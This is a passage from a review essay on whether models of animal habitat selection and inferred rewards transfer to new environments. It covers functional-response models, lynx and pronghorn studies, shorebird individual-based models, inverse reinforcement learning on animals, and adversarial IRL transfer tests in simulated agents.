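| Meadow's share of the new landscape | Actual use of meadow | Predicted with a constant coefficient | Predicted with the GFR |
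|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 12% | 52% |
| 65% | 72% | 83% | 70% |
| 98% | 72% | 99% | 93% |

The GFR is nearly right at 65%, which lies between the landscapes that supplied the data. At 5% and 98% it is still more accurate than the constant coefficient, but it is off by about 20 percentage points. The straight line doesn't capture the sharp bends in the true relationship near both ends of the scale.

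### Ten simulated landscapes and eleven wolves

Matthiopoulos and colleagues found a similar pattern with the food-and-cover animal. They generated ten training landscapes, setting the overall amounts of food and cover at random between 1 and 100 units. They then compared three versions of the GFR with a random-effects model, which gives each training landscape its own coefficients but can use only the average coefficients for a new landscape.

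| New landscape | Food | Cover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the training range | 50 | 50 | All four models did equally well |
| Towards the edge of the range | 80 | 60 | The GFRs did considerably better than the random-effects model |
| Outside the range | 120 | 120 | All four did poorly, two of the GFRs less so |

The result in the middle row is the best evidence for the method, because the random-effects model had the same data and did worse. In the bottom row, both the simplest GFR and the random-effects model misplaced many features of the animal's distribution. The second-order GFR and one that also had random effects did better.

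The wolf test was less clear-cut. Using summer data from 11 wolves, Matthiopoulos and colleagues left out each wolf in turn, fitted a simple GFR and a random-effects model to the other ten, and predicted the one left out. They compared both predictions with a model fitted directly to that wolf, and the GFR was closer for eight of the 11. If the two methods were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the GFR would be closer for at least eight wolves about 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

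It is also weak evidence about new landscapes. The wolves belonged to only five packs, so at least seven of them had a packmate, and packmates experience similar conditions. When one wolf was left out, the training set usually still included data from its range. The packs were also neighbours, which Matthiopoulos and colleagues mention as one reason the gains were smaller than in the simulation. Another reason they give is that real wolves differ from each other even in the same surroundings. The GFR also needed the average conditions in the missing wolf's home range, which came from that wolf's own tracking data. A valley that wolves haven't reached has no such data, so someone would have to guess where the home ranges will be.

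In a harder test of the GFR, researchers used it and a random-effects model to predict how strongly Canadian elk selected mixed forest, which depended on how near roads were, and how strongly they avoided roads, which depended on how much mixed forest was available. They found no significant difference between the models in either case (p = 0.71 and p = 0.60). The GFR's estimates were slightly better on average but varied more, as expected from a model with more terms. Changes in the roads and forest around an elk didn't affect the accuracy of either model. The main problem was that both did worse for elk whose avoidance of roads differed from that of the rest of the population, which a rule for how the average elk responds to availability couldn't fix.

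Varying coefficients also gave inconsistent results in the sage-grouse study, where they helped predict which land broods used but not which land nesting females used.

### More flexible versions of the GFR

Aldossari's thesis examines whether the straight lines are the problem. It replaces them with more flexible curves and combines the GFR with machine learning methods, including random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In the random forest version, each branch of a tree ends in its own small GFR. Aldossari tested the models on data left out of the fitting and scored them with R². A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average everywhere, and a negative score is worse.

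| Data | Constant coefficients | Simplest GFR | GFR with random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animals, food and temperature | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Simulated animals, food and cover | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Sparrows in 32 British colonies | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| The same 11 wolves | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

The simplest GFR predicted better than constant coefficients in three of the four data sets, usually by a modest amount. The sparrow and wolf scores are medians with a very wide spread, so the small differences between the first two columns mean little for those animals. The random forest's gains are much larger, but the thesis doesn't compare it on these data with a random forest that lacks the availability terms. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from the flexibility of the trees rather than from functional responses.

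The increase from 0.16 to 0.77 for the wolves needs particular caution because Aldossari also left out one wolf at a time, so packmates usually remained in the training data. Packmates have similar average conditions, so a flexible model could in effect identify the pack from those averages and predict that the missing wolf behaved like the others. That would work for another wolf in a known pack but not for a new pack. The sparrow test is better here because it left out a whole colony each time, although it concerns which places the birds occupied rather than how they moved.

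Making a model more flexible can also worsen its predictions. In the food-and-cover simulation, Aldossari left out each of 20 landscapes in turn and gradually added higher powers of the habitat variables to the GFR. The score rose from 0.43 for the simplest version to 0.59 with powers up to the fifth, then fell to 0.30 with the eighth and −3.43 with the ninth. Each landscape had 2,500 observations, but the model had only 19 landscapes to learn from at a time, and the number of landscapes limits how much it can learn about the effect of availability. Penalising large coefficients prevented this drop, and the best penalised version scored 0.64.

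### Lynx from three states

A simpler way to improve transfer is to fit one ordinary model to data from several populations. In *Improved prediction of Canada lynx distribution through regional model transferability*, Olson, Bjornlie and colleagues (2021) used GPS and satellite collar data from 17 lynx in Washington, 66 in Montana and 10 in Wyoming. They related the locations to 16 variables describing climate, terrain, vegetation and human activity, and averaged six types of model. They built a model for each population and several for all three together. The table gives AUCs on withheld collar data, with the best pooled model in the last row.

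| Model fitted to | Tested in Montana | Tested in Washington | Tested in Wyoming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Washington | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Wyoming | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The pooled model did about as well in each population as that population's own model. But its training data came from all three populations, so none of its scores in the table measures transfer. Olson and colleagues also withheld locations at random, so the same lynx supplied both training and test data. Fitting a model to two populations and testing it on the third would have shown whether pooling helps in a new place, but they don't report that comparison.

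They did have a separate set of 650 lynx records, mostly from genetic samples, dens and camera traps. The pooled models had AUCs above 0.80 on these records in each of the three populations. This is stronger evidence because the records came from different methods and often from different animals, though still largely from areas that had supplied training data. The set also included 103 records from Idaho, between the main populations, which come closer to a test of transfer.

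The transfers between single populations suggest that similarity of conditions matters more than distance when choosing data for a model, although three populations are few to judge by. The Washington model predicted the Wyoming population much better than the Montana model did, even though Wyoming is about 1,000 km from the Washington population and only 600 km from the Montana one. Olson and colleagues compared the conditions at lynx locations and found that Washington fell between the other two. Wyoming was drier than Montana and had more varied forest.

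More data from the same place barely helped. A Montana model that used 5% of the available locations had an AUC of 0.46 in Wyoming, and one that used all 22,510 had 0.48. The pooled model that predicted best in Wyoming used only a tenth of the Montana locations, so that they didn't outweigh the data from other populations. Collaring more lynx in Montana would probably improve predictions in Wyoming less than collaring a few somewhere with different conditions.

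The choice of available points remained a problem. Drawing them from a population's own area instead of the whole region improved five of the six transfers. In the sixth, from Wyoming to Washington, it cut the AUC from 0.79 to 0.47.

### Pronghorn that differ from each other

Pooling hides differences between animals, and the elk results suggest that those differences can matter more than availability. Winter and colleagues (2024) model both in *Forecasting animal distribution through individual habitat selection*. They used GPS data from 238 pronghorn in Utah and fitted a separate RSF to each animal in each season of each year. They then used a second set of regressions to relate the RSF coefficients to season, sex, region, whether the animal migrated, and the conditions available to it.

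The second stage weights each coefficient by one divided by its squared standard error. A coefficient with a standard error of 0.2 therefore counts 25 times as much as one with a standard error of 1. This reduces the problem Holbrook and colleagues identified, in which a few chance visits to a rare habitat produce a misleading trend.

Winter and colleagues found that pronghorn varied greatly in which habitat features they sought or avoided, and how strongly. Season, sex, migration and regional conditions explained some of this variation. The researchers separated the rest into lasting differences between animals and changes within the same animal. They used the results to predict selection coefficients across Utah, and from those they mapped pronghorn distribution over 220,000 km² in 30-metre cells.

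They fitted the second stage to data from 2018–2020 and used it to predict 2021. This is a proper forecast, but it is for the same state and only a year ahead. In the Southern Ocean study, predicting a later year was much easier than predicting another population. The map also covers areas where nobody had tracked pronghorn, and the 2021 data can test it there only if some of the animals tracked that year lived in those areas.

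### What an animal chooses and what it can reach

A GFR describes a landscape by how much of each habitat it contains, not how the habitats are arranged. SSFs can account for arrangement, but analysts can easily lose this advantage when they turn the fitted model into a map.

The shortcut is to score every cell with the selection coefficients, as if they came from an RSF. To see what goes wrong, suppose that meadow has a weight of three and forest a weight of one, and that without habitat effects an animal would be as likely to move from one cell to another as to move back. The long-run use of each cell is then proportional to

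its own weight × the average weight of the cells within reach

where the average gives more influence to cells that the animal can reach more easily. The reason is that the flow of moves between two cells is the same in both directions, since each flow is proportional to the movement probability times both weights. An animal therefore spends more time in a meadow surrounded by meadow than in an isolated one.

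| Arrangement (both landscapes are half meadow) | Average weight around meadow | Average weight around forest | Long-run use of meadow | Use predicted by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine mosaic | 2 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| One large meadow beside one large forest (ignoring the boundary) | 3 | 1 | 90% | 75% |

Meadow has a selection weight of three in both landscapes, so a step-selection function (SSF) would transfer between them. A resource selection function (RSF) fitted to long-run use would not transfer, because it would give meadow a weight of three in the mosaic and nine in the other landscape. A generalized functional response (GFR) based on average availability couldn't fix this, because average availability is the same in both.

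Signer and colleagues (2017) compared the shortcut with simulated movement, using virtual animals whose true use of space they could calculate. Simulation always gave the better map. The shortcut overestimated home-range size and underestimated how much use varied from place to place, and the difference was largest in complex landscapes. But the virtual animals moved as an SSF assumes, so the study tests the mapping, not whether real animals keep their coefficients in a new landscape.

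Forrest and colleagues cite Rogers and colleagues (2025) on the alternative mentioned earlier, solving for long-run use directly. This removes the sampling error of random simulation and is sometimes faster. It makes the calculation more accurate, but a wrong coefficient will still produce a wrong map, as probably happened with the male grizzly bears in berry season.

### Recognising an extrapolation

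In their August 2026 review, Forrest and colleagues treat extrapolation as something to measure and report, because planners often need predictions for conditions that no tracked animal has experienced. They suggest starting with simple plots that compare each habitat variable's range in the training data and the target area. Their water buffalo, for example, covered most of the range of vegetation greenness in northern Australia, but all of them lived on a floodplain below 100 metres, so there is no data for modelling how they would respond to higher ground.

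Checking one variable at a time can miss unfamiliar combinations. Green vegetation and steep slopes might each be common in the training data but never occur together. Forrest and colleagues therefore prefer continuous scores based on all the variables together, like the one described earlier, and recommend minimum-and-maximum checks only for a quick look. Mapping the score shows where the predictions are riskiest, and plotting it against each variable shows which variable is responsible for the risk. The analyst can then leave the risky areas off the map, shade them, or use a method that limits how far predictions can extend beyond the training data. Comparing the map with and without those areas shows whether the main conclusion depends on them.

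Predictions also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Forrest and colleagues fitted three models of how the same buffalo responded to greenness. In the straight-line model, it preferred less green places. In the quadratic model, its preference peaked at a greenness of about 0.25, and a more flexible curve had two peaks, near 0.2 and 0.3. Such curves can diverge widely beyond the observed range, where the tracking data can't show which is right.

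Forrest and colleagues advise validating a model on withheld data that are new in the same way as the target, so a model meant for new regions should be tested on withheld regions. Most of the wolf and lynx scores above would not meet this standard. Forrest and colleagues also warn that a model can predict single steps well and still mispredict long-run use of the landscape.

A GFR's predictions depend on averages across the whole landscape, so an ecologist should compare the new landscape's averages with those of the training landscapes, as well as checking individual cells. The training data may include thousands of cells, but each landscape provides only one set of averages, and there were about five sets for the wolves.

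None of these checks can show that an animal will respond to familiar conditions as it did before. Forrest and colleagues state that the coefficients in an SSF are correlations and that simulations assume they stay constant. They report that Whittington and colleagues (2022) simulated grizzly bears and wolves with and without existing urban development, and estimated that development had reduced connectivity by 85%. That estimate depends on the assumption of constant coefficients, and nobody can check it by tracking animals through the same landscape without the development.

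### Stable preferences or interpolation?

An ordinary RSF assumes that selection is the same everywhere. A GFR lets selection vary with availability, but assumes that the rule relating the two is the same everywhere. If that rule came from the animal's underlying goals, the GFR would have recovered something like a stable preference.

The simulated animal provides the best test because its goals are known. In every landscape, it feeds until it is full and then hides. A model that had recovered those rules could have predicted its behaviour with 120 units of food and cover as well as with 50. The GFRs predicted well within the range of the training landscapes and poorly outside it, as expected from interpolation. Aldossari found that two very different models estimated similar coefficients for this animal, and that the coefficients changed with availability in ways that made sense given its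 rules, which is a reason to trust the estimates within the range of the data. But a fitted curve can reproduce the effects of hunger without representing hunger itself, so its predictions may fail outside that range.

A GFR is still a feature-based policy, as defined earlier, with landscape composition added to its features. The model pooled from three lynx populations is also a feature-based policy, as is the pronghorn model, which adds sex and migration as well. Separating movement from selection goes further, because the simulation can predict the effect of a habitat arrangement that no tracked animal has experienced. However, it can't distinguish between animals choosing a ridge for itself and choosing it for the lake behind it, because the coefficient would already include either attraction.

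Interpolation can be good enough for many purposes if the data include conditions on either side of those in the target landscape. Matthiopoulos and colleagues suggest collecting data at the extremes of a species' range, so that predictions for the interior fall between landscapes already sampled. The lynx results are consistent with this, since a model based on intermediate conditions transferred best. This strategy helps little when a new mine or a warmer climate produces conditions outside anything the species has experienced.

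## Do models with an explicit goal predict changed environments better?

Some ecologists start from an animal's goal instead of a record of past choices, because they can't interpolate to conditions that no tracked animal has met. For example, they simulate an animal that is trying to survive the winter and calculate what it would do after its habitat changes. If the goal stays the same after the change, such a model should predict behaviour better than coefficients estimated from past behaviour.

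Researchers can assume an animal's goal, on the grounds that natural selection favours animals that survive and breed, or they can infer it from the animal's tracks, as in IRL. The claim from machine learning is about inferred goals, but the best evidence about changed environments comes from models that assume the goal.

### Shorebirds that have to find enough food

When a developer wants to build on a mudflat, coastal managers need to know how many birds would die as a result. Stillman and Goss-Custard (2010), in *Individual-based ecology of coastal birds*, argue that habitat association models can't predict this number. An RSF might predict where the displaced birds would go, but not whether they would find enough to eat there.

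The alternative is an individual-based model, which simulates every bird separately. *Evidence-based conservation in a changing world* (Brown and Stillman, 2021) reviews 53 applications of one family of these models, covering 28 species of waterbird in nine countries. The models divide a site into patches, each with its own food supply. Each simulated bird feeds where and when it can maximise its fitness, which over a single winter mostly means its chance of survival. Its intake depends on how much food there is and how many competitors are feeding nearby. If a bird can't meet its daily energy needs, it feeds for longer, then draws on its reserves, and starves when they run out.

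An invented estuary shows how such a model predicts the effects of habitat loss. The estuary has two equal mudflats and 100 birds, which can feed for 10 hours a day. A bird alone on a flat takes in 60 units of energy an hour, and its hourly intake falls by one unit for every five birds that share the flat. The birds split evenly between the flats, since none could then take in more energy by moving. Each needs 400 units a day in mild weather and 480 in cold weather.

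| Situation | Intake per hour | Hours of feeding needed (10 available) |
|---|---|---|
| Both flats, mild weather | 50 | 8 |
| Both flats, cold weather | 50 | 9.6 |
| One flat lost, mild weather | 40 | 10 |
| One flat lost, cold weather | 40 | 12 |

The birds can survive the cold or the loss of a flat, but not both. With one flat gone, a cold spell leaves each bird 80 units short every day, so a reserve of 1,600 units would last 20 days. The model predicts this even if no past winter combined the two. Brown and Stillman similarly report that in many of their case studies, birds might have coped with one adverse change but not with two.

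Stillman, Goss-Custard and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting mortality in novel environments*, tested an early version on oystercatchers that eat mussels on the Exe estuary in England. They adjusted the model to match the starvation rates of 1976–80, then predicted the rates in a separate sample of years up to 1991, when the estuary held more birds. The model predicted the rise in mortality that came with the larger population, although bird numbers were outside the range used to build it. A model can get a death rate right for the wrong reasons, but this one also did reasonably well at predicting details such as the stage of the winter at which birds starved, how long they fed on mussels by day and by night, and when they began feeding in fields at high tide as well.

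A barrage in Cardiff Bay, Wales, provided a harder test by removing the mudflats where redshank fed. In *Test of a behavior-based individual-based model*, Goss-Custard, Burton and colleagues (2006) set one parameter so that their model reproduced winter mortality before the loss. The model then predicted that mortality would increase by 3.65%, and the observed increase was 3.17% (presumably percentage points in both cases). The loss mainly crowded the birds together. In the simulations, the extra deaths occurred because the birds got in each other's way and used up the food faster.

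Field data support the view that the loss of the mudflats caused the deaths. According to *Impacts of sudden winter habitat loss on the body condition and survival*, the annual survival of adult redshank from Cardiff Bay fell from 84.6% to 77.8% after the barrage closed, while that of adults already living at Rhymney did not change significantly. The model predicted winter mortality, not the annual survival of displaced adults, so the sizes of the two changes can't be compared. The model's prediction was much more accurate than a forecast of no change, but this is a single before-and-after comparison, so some of that accuracy could be luck.

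*An individual behaviour-based model can predict shorebird mortality* covers a longer series, from 1990 to 1999, for oystercatchers in the Wash, a large bay in eastern England. Using each year's food supply, number of birds and temperature, the model correctly identified the winters with low mortality (1–2%) and those with high mortality (10–26%). This is easier than predicting how many birds will die, because the two groups are so far apart. Still, the conditions varied a lot, and the data came from routine monitoring rather than a special study.

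Most of the 53 applications haven't had a test like the one in Cardiff. Brown and Stillman explain that modellers often use these models to forecast the effects of future developments but can check them only against past or present conditions. Confidence in the forecasts depends on assuming that birds will still maximise fitness after the change and that their basic physiology will stay the same. Waterbirds are also unusually good subjects because their food hardly moves and observers can watch them directly on open ground. A model of elk or grizzly bears would have to account for predators and forest cover, and observers can't see the animals for most of the day.

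### How much of the success belongs to the goal?

The main objection to these models is that they need a lot of physiological detail, which gives modellers many opportunities to tune them. Stillman and colleagues found that the accuracy of their predictions depended on virtually all the parameters. *Linking models of animal behaviour and habitat management* (2003) reports experiments on young Atlantic salmon at different river flows, which suggested that models built from first behavioural principles may have to be unexpectedly complex and specific to one species. Goss-Custard and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they took many of their values from published work and estimate that such a model takes only a few weeks to set up when it needs no new fieldwork. This is possible because of decades of research on shorebirds, and few other groups of animals have a similar body of research.

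A tuned model can fit perfectly and still predict a new environment wrongly. Suppose a modeller of the invented estuary knows only that birds take in 50 units an hour while both flats are open. The model fits if a lone bird gets 60 units and crowding reduces that by 10, but it fits equally well if a lone bird gets 50 and crowding has no effect. When one flat disappears, intake falls to 40 in the first version and stays at 50 in the second. The example of the lake behind the ridge has the same ambiguity. The Cardiff result is therefore stronger evidence than a good fit to the winters before the barrage, because matching the old mortality rate did not guarantee predicting the right increase.

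Many of the Wash oystercatchers died, both in reality and in the model, when the population had eaten only a fraction of the food. In the model, competition kept the least dominant birds away from part of the food, and the least efficient foragers died before the remaining food ran out. A simplified version without interference or individual differences made incorrect predictions. Its birds presumably still tried to survive, so the goal alone was not enough to make the predictions accurate.

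The sensitivity analysis by Stillman and colleagues also supports this, because parameters for the birds' energy gain and use affected the predictions more than behavioural parameters did. The model also kept much of its predictive power when a simple curve relating intake to the amount of mussels replaced its detailed account of foraging. Stillman and colleagues add that the behavioural parameters still mattered, since the predictions start from them. But a bird that can't eat enough will starve whatever it is trying to do, so correctly predicting the death rate is only weak evidence about the birds' goal. Where they choose to feed is better evidence, and part of the model predicted with good precision how many would use each mussel bed at low tide.

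These results show that goal-based models can predict outcomes in changed conditions, but not that they do so better than an RSF or SSF, because none of the results includes that comparison. Mortality can't be used to compare them, because RSFs and SSFs don't predict it. A fair comparison would be to fit both kinds of model before a mudflat disappears and then check how well each predicts where the birds feed afterwards.

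### Which goal should the model assume?

Even if animals maximise fitness, a modeller has to decide what that means for an animal choosing where to spend the day. In *Analysis of habitat-selection rules using an individual-based model*, Railsback and Harvey (2002) gave simulated trout three goals: to maximise current growth, to maximise current survival, and to maximise "expected maturity", roughly the chance of living long enough to reach breeding size. They judged each goal by whether the simulated fish showed six patterns of habitat selection seen in real trout.

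A simplified example shows how these goals can favor different choices. Suppose a trout must grow by 60 units before it can breed. In fast water, it grows by two units a day and has a 99% chance of surviving each day. In a quiet pool, its daily chance of survival is 99.9%, but it grows more slowly, at a rate that depends on the food supply.

| Food in the pool | Chance of reaching breeding size in fast water | Chance of reaching breeding size in the pool | Best choice for fastest growth | Best choice for survival today | Best choice for expected maturity |
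|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful (growth of 0.5 a day) | 74% | 89% | Fast water | Pool | Pool |
| Scarce (growth of 0.1 a day) | 74% | 55% | Fast water | Pool | Fast water |

Only the trout that maximises expected maturity changes its choice when food runs low. Someone who fitted a resource selection function (RSF) in each situation would report that the trout's preference had reversed, although its goal had not changed. Railsback and Harvey argue that models are more likely to apply generally if they include both energy intake and survival, because both are critical to fitness.

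The trout study tests goals against patterns that biologists already knew about, so it isn't a forecast. Like IRL, it treats the goal as a hypothesis that behaviour can count against. But Railsback and Harvey compared only three goals, each with a biological reason behind it. IRL typically searches through every possible weighting of a set of features, which makes a wrong goal much more likely to fit well.

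### Rewards attached to places

The lion study by Cobb and colleagues relies on the lion's acceleration instead of a list of actions or reward features. The researchers first fit a smooth curve to the GPS track and calculate the lion's acceleration at each point. They then use a second statistical model to extend these accelerations across the map, giving an arrow for every place and time. Places where the arrows converge are attractors, and places where they spread apart are repellers. Finally, they measure how far the data have shifted each estimate from its starting assumption, so that they don't mistake places with little information for attractors.

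Cobb and colleagues tested the method on four simulated agents whose true utility had two peaks that varied over time. It tracked the peaks well, but the agents moved exactly as the method assumes. The real data were 200 location fixes from one lion over less than 12 days. The two waterholes the lion visited most lay near the strongest average attractors. The model hadn't been given any waterhole locations, so this is a real success. However, an ordinary map of where the lion spent its time might also have picked out those waterholes, and the study doesn't report that comparison.

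The resulting utility is defined only for specific map positions at specific times, so it can't be applied to another reserve, or even to the same reserve a month later. A model in which the lion valued water could be applied in both cases, but an analyst would have to add water as a feature after seeing where the attractors were.

A much larger study has a similar limitation. In *TRAIL-IRL*, Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026) inferred rewards from the autumn movements of 79 white storks tagged in south-western Germany, some of them tracked in several years. They divided the migration corridor through western Europe and Africa into 7,893 cells, each 20 km across, and estimated the dynamics from 10,343 daily movements. The state is the cell the bird occupies, and the actions are to stay or to move in one of eight compass directions. The reward has five features: the two map coordinates expected for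 the next day, their squares, and whether the bird stays.

In the model, the birds follow the soft choice rule with a discount factor of 0.95. Zhu and colleagues let both the reward and the noise level vary between tracks, because a bird that wanders may have different preferences or may pursue the same ones less consistently. They fitted 20 combinations and chose among them with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The selected combination had four rewards and three noise levels. Two of the rewards favour flying south-west, one favours remaining in the north, and one favours going further south. In simulations where the true number of groups was known, the method found it in at least 90% of runs.

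For the real storks, a version with three rewards scored almost as well as the one with four, so the number of distinct goals is uncertain. Some of the apparent noise may also be purposeful behaviour that the five features can't represent. Storks with higher noise levels tended to be further ahead on the migration route, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that birds in front may be searching for rising air.

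A reward for being further south-west doesn't show what a stork wants there. A stork's probability of belonging to the group that stayed north was about 11 percentage points higher for each year of age. Zhu and colleagues consider whether dominant adults stay because they can get enough food without migrating. They cite a study in which adult storks outcompeted young ones at landfills and ate nearly four times as much food in the core feeding areas. If those landfills closed, a model that rewards food might predict that the adults would leave, while one that rewards northern coordinates would predict that they would stay.

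The mouse study has the advantage that at least one of the animals' goals is known. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, analysed recordings of thirsty mice in a branching maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which had water. The state is the mouse's position in the maze, and an action is a move to a neighbouring position. An algorithm from earlier work first sorted the tracks into water seeking, home seeking and exploration. Wang and colleagues then learned a set of features from how actions lead to new positions, fitted a policy for each type of track by imitation, and subtracted the discounted future value to obtain a reward.

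In a simulated grid of nine squares, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. Nobody knows a mouse's true rewards, so Wang and colleagues used rewards inferred by another method as their standard for the maze. They also made an ideal map, with a reward only at the water port when the mouse seeks water and only at the home cage when it heads home. Both sets of inferred rewards had a correlation of only about 0.4 with this map.

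The estimated reward for water seeking is high at the water port and along the paths that lead to it. A mouse gets nothing to drink on those paths, so the estimate probably includes some of the value of reaching the water later. If someone moved the water, the old paths would still attract the simulated mouse. The sorting also partly determines where the estimated reward is high, because a track counts as water seeking only if it heads for the port.

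### Guppies that follow the group

Schafer and colleagues used data from 26 trials in which an earlier team released ten guppies in one corner of a square tank and filmed them until one reached a shaded shelter in the opposite corner. They described a guppy's state by two angles instead of its map position. One is how far the fish would have to turn to match the group's average direction, and the other is how far it would have to turn to face the shelter. Dividing each angle into 36 bins gives 1,296 states. The model has no separate actions because the fish in effect chooses its next state.

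Schafer and colleagues estimated the cost-to-go of each state. Their features were either one indicator per state or 819 overlapping curves that smooth the estimates across neighbouring states. The cost-to-go was lowest for fish aligned with the group and varied less with the direction of the shelter, so they conclude that guppies value moving together more than heading for shelter.

They checked this result under two assumptions about how the fish would move if no state were better than another. One assumption was that a fish is equally likely to turn to any state, whatever its present one. This has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. In the formula given earlier, the passive probability then cancels, leaving

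probability of the next state = exp(−cost-to-go) ÷ (the same quantity added up over all states)

The current state no longer affects the estimate, so apart from some smoothing, the estimated cost-to-go is just the negative logarithm of how often fish entered each state. If they entered one state 200 times and another 50 times, the second has a cost-to-go higher by ln 4, or 1.39. Every state is also one move away from every other, so no state gives better access to later states, and the immediate cost differs from the cost-to-go only by a constant. In this version, IRL has therefore only mapped how often fish used each state. The other assumption, a random walk in which small turns are more likely than large ones, does make some states harder to reach, but it gave similar estimates.

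Angles to the group and the shelter can be measured in any tank, so these costs could be applied to a new one. But the estimates partly reflect the original tank. The cost-to-go was lowest when the shelter lay 35° to 55° to a fish's right, rather than straight ahead. Schafer and colleagues point out that many of the fish first crossed the tank to the left, so they had to turn right later. Guppies released in a different corner might not show this bias to the right.

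### Four rewards without a transfer test

The four studies checked their rewards in different ways:

| Animals | What the reward or cost depends on | Main check with real animals |
|---|---|---|
| One lion | Map position and time | Overlap with known waterholes |
| White storks | Map position and staying put | Fit compared with simpler reward models, and links with age |
| Mice | Position and movement in one maze | Similarity to rewards inferred by another method |
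| Guppies | Direction relative to the group and the shelter | Similar results under two assumptions about movement |

In their main analyses, none of the four papers tested an inferred reward in an environment that had supplied no data, and none compared it with policy copying. Four papers are a small sample of the work on animals, so other researchers may have run such a test. The closest experiment here is by Wang and colleagues, on macaques copying figures on a touchscreen. After training on simple strokes and practised figures, their method matched 87% of the strokes in new figures to strokes it had already learned. This shows that components of movement recur in new tasks, but the experiment did not infer a reward.

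Comparing the inferred reward with a copied policy in the original maze would have been uninformative. Wang and colleagues compute the reward from a copied policy, so planning with that reward in the same maze should reproduce that policy. The two methods' predictions can differ only when something changes. A simple test would be to move the water to another dead end. A copied policy would predict that the mouse goes to the old port, and so would a reward attached to maze positions. A reward attached to water would predict that the mouse goes to the new port, but only if the model also included how the mouse learns where the water is.

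### Why a good assumed goal doesn't show that goals can be inferred

The shorebird results give some support to part of the claim about rewards. Stillman and colleagues assumed that the basis of a bird's decisions would stay the same when conditions changed, and their predictions held for bird numbers that had not been used to build the model. The Cardiff model's predictions also held after a loss of habitat. These successes would be harder to explain if the birds' goals had changed along with the estuary.

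But the modellers took the goal from evolutionary theory, not from the birds' movements. They took the energy values largely from physiology, and used observed behaviour and mortality mainly to adjust and check the result. IRL has to infer the goal from the movements, which may not be possible even if the goal is stable.

Suppose, for example, that some birds in the invented estuary feed only until they have met their daily needs, while others eat as much as they can. After one flat disappears, both kinds feed for all 10 available hours in mild weather, so their tracks could be identical. An observer who began recording then couldn't tell the two goals apart. If the flat were restored, the birds that stop once they have met their needs would feed for eight hours, while the others would still feed for 10. An IRL study that had inferred the wrong goal would then mispredict the birds' behaviour,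 even though the birds' goals had not changed.

Recording both situations would separate these two goals, just as data from a second landscape distinguished the lake from the ridge. Measuring the birds' energy reserves would also help, as tracking hunger would for the elk that grazes until it is full. The shorebird models already include those reserves. None of the four IRL studies includes hunger, thirst or energy in the animal's state, although sorting the mouse tracks into types partly makes up for this.

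## When do rewards learned by machines transfer to new environments?

None of the four animal studies tested an inferred reward in a changed environment, but machine learning researchers have done so with simulated agents. They choose a reward for an agent, known as the expert, and record its behaviour. They then infer a reward from the recordings, change the environment, and measure how well an agent guided by the inferred reward does there. Because they know the true reward, they can score the result exactly, which isn't possible with real animals. Some also run the same test on a policy copied from the expert.

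Several rewards can explain the same behaviour, as in the example of the lake behind the ridge. Whether an inferred reward transfers depends largely on which of these the method happens to find.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Attach any number, called a potential, to each state, and change the reward as follows:

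shaped reward = original reward + discount factor × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

Whatever the potentials are, shaping changes when an agent receives its rewards but not which policy is best, because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone how much shaping an estimated reward contains.

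Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left into a room with a charger, worth 4, or right into an empty room, worth 0. The robot follows the soft choice rule and doesn't discount the future. Giving the charger room a potential moves some of the charger's value to the turn that leads there. Then someone swaps the corridors, so turning right leads to the charger.

| Potential of the charger room | Reward for turning left | Reward in the charger room | Probability of left before the swap | Probability of left after the swap |
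|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |

All four rewards explain the original behaviour perfectly. After the swap, the first predicts the robot's behaviour correctly and the second comes close, but the other two wrongly predict that it will go to the empty room. The last is effectively a copied policy. An estimate can therefore be useful even if it includes some shaping, as long as it places most of the value on what the robot is actually pursuing.

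The problem comes from attaching the bonus to an action. "Turn left" earned a bonus because of where it used to lead, so the reward encodes the old dynamics. If the bonus were instead attached to arriving in the charger room, it would move to the right-hand corridor along with the charger, and all four rewards would predict 2%.

### A moved wall and an ant with two bad legs

Fu and colleagues designed their method, adversarial IRL, to exclude shaping from the reward it learns. In adversarial methods, a program called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the agent learns to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the expert's. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses this training to copy the expert's policy. When the copy is perfect, the discriminator gives every action the same score, so its scores can't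 serve as a reward.

Adversarial IRL splits the discriminator's score into a reward and a shaping term, and in its transferable version the reward depends only on the current state. In the robot example, this reward can't depend on whether the robot turns left, so only the first row of the table remains. Fu and colleagues proved that the method recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the outcome of each action is certain, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

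The first test used small random environments with 16 states and four actions. A learned reward that depended only on the state matched the true reward and led to the best possible policy under new dynamics. When the reward could also depend on actions, the resulting policy did only slightly better than acting at random.

Fu and colleagues then ran two harder tests. In the first, a point had to travel around a wall to a goal, and then they moved the gap from the left side to the right. In the second, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then they shrank and disabled two of its front legs. The table gives average scores over five runs; higher is better.

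| Method | Maze with the moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy copied with GAIL, reused directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Older IRL method, reward based on states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Older IRL method, reward based on states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward based on states only | Reached the goal consistently | 130.3 |

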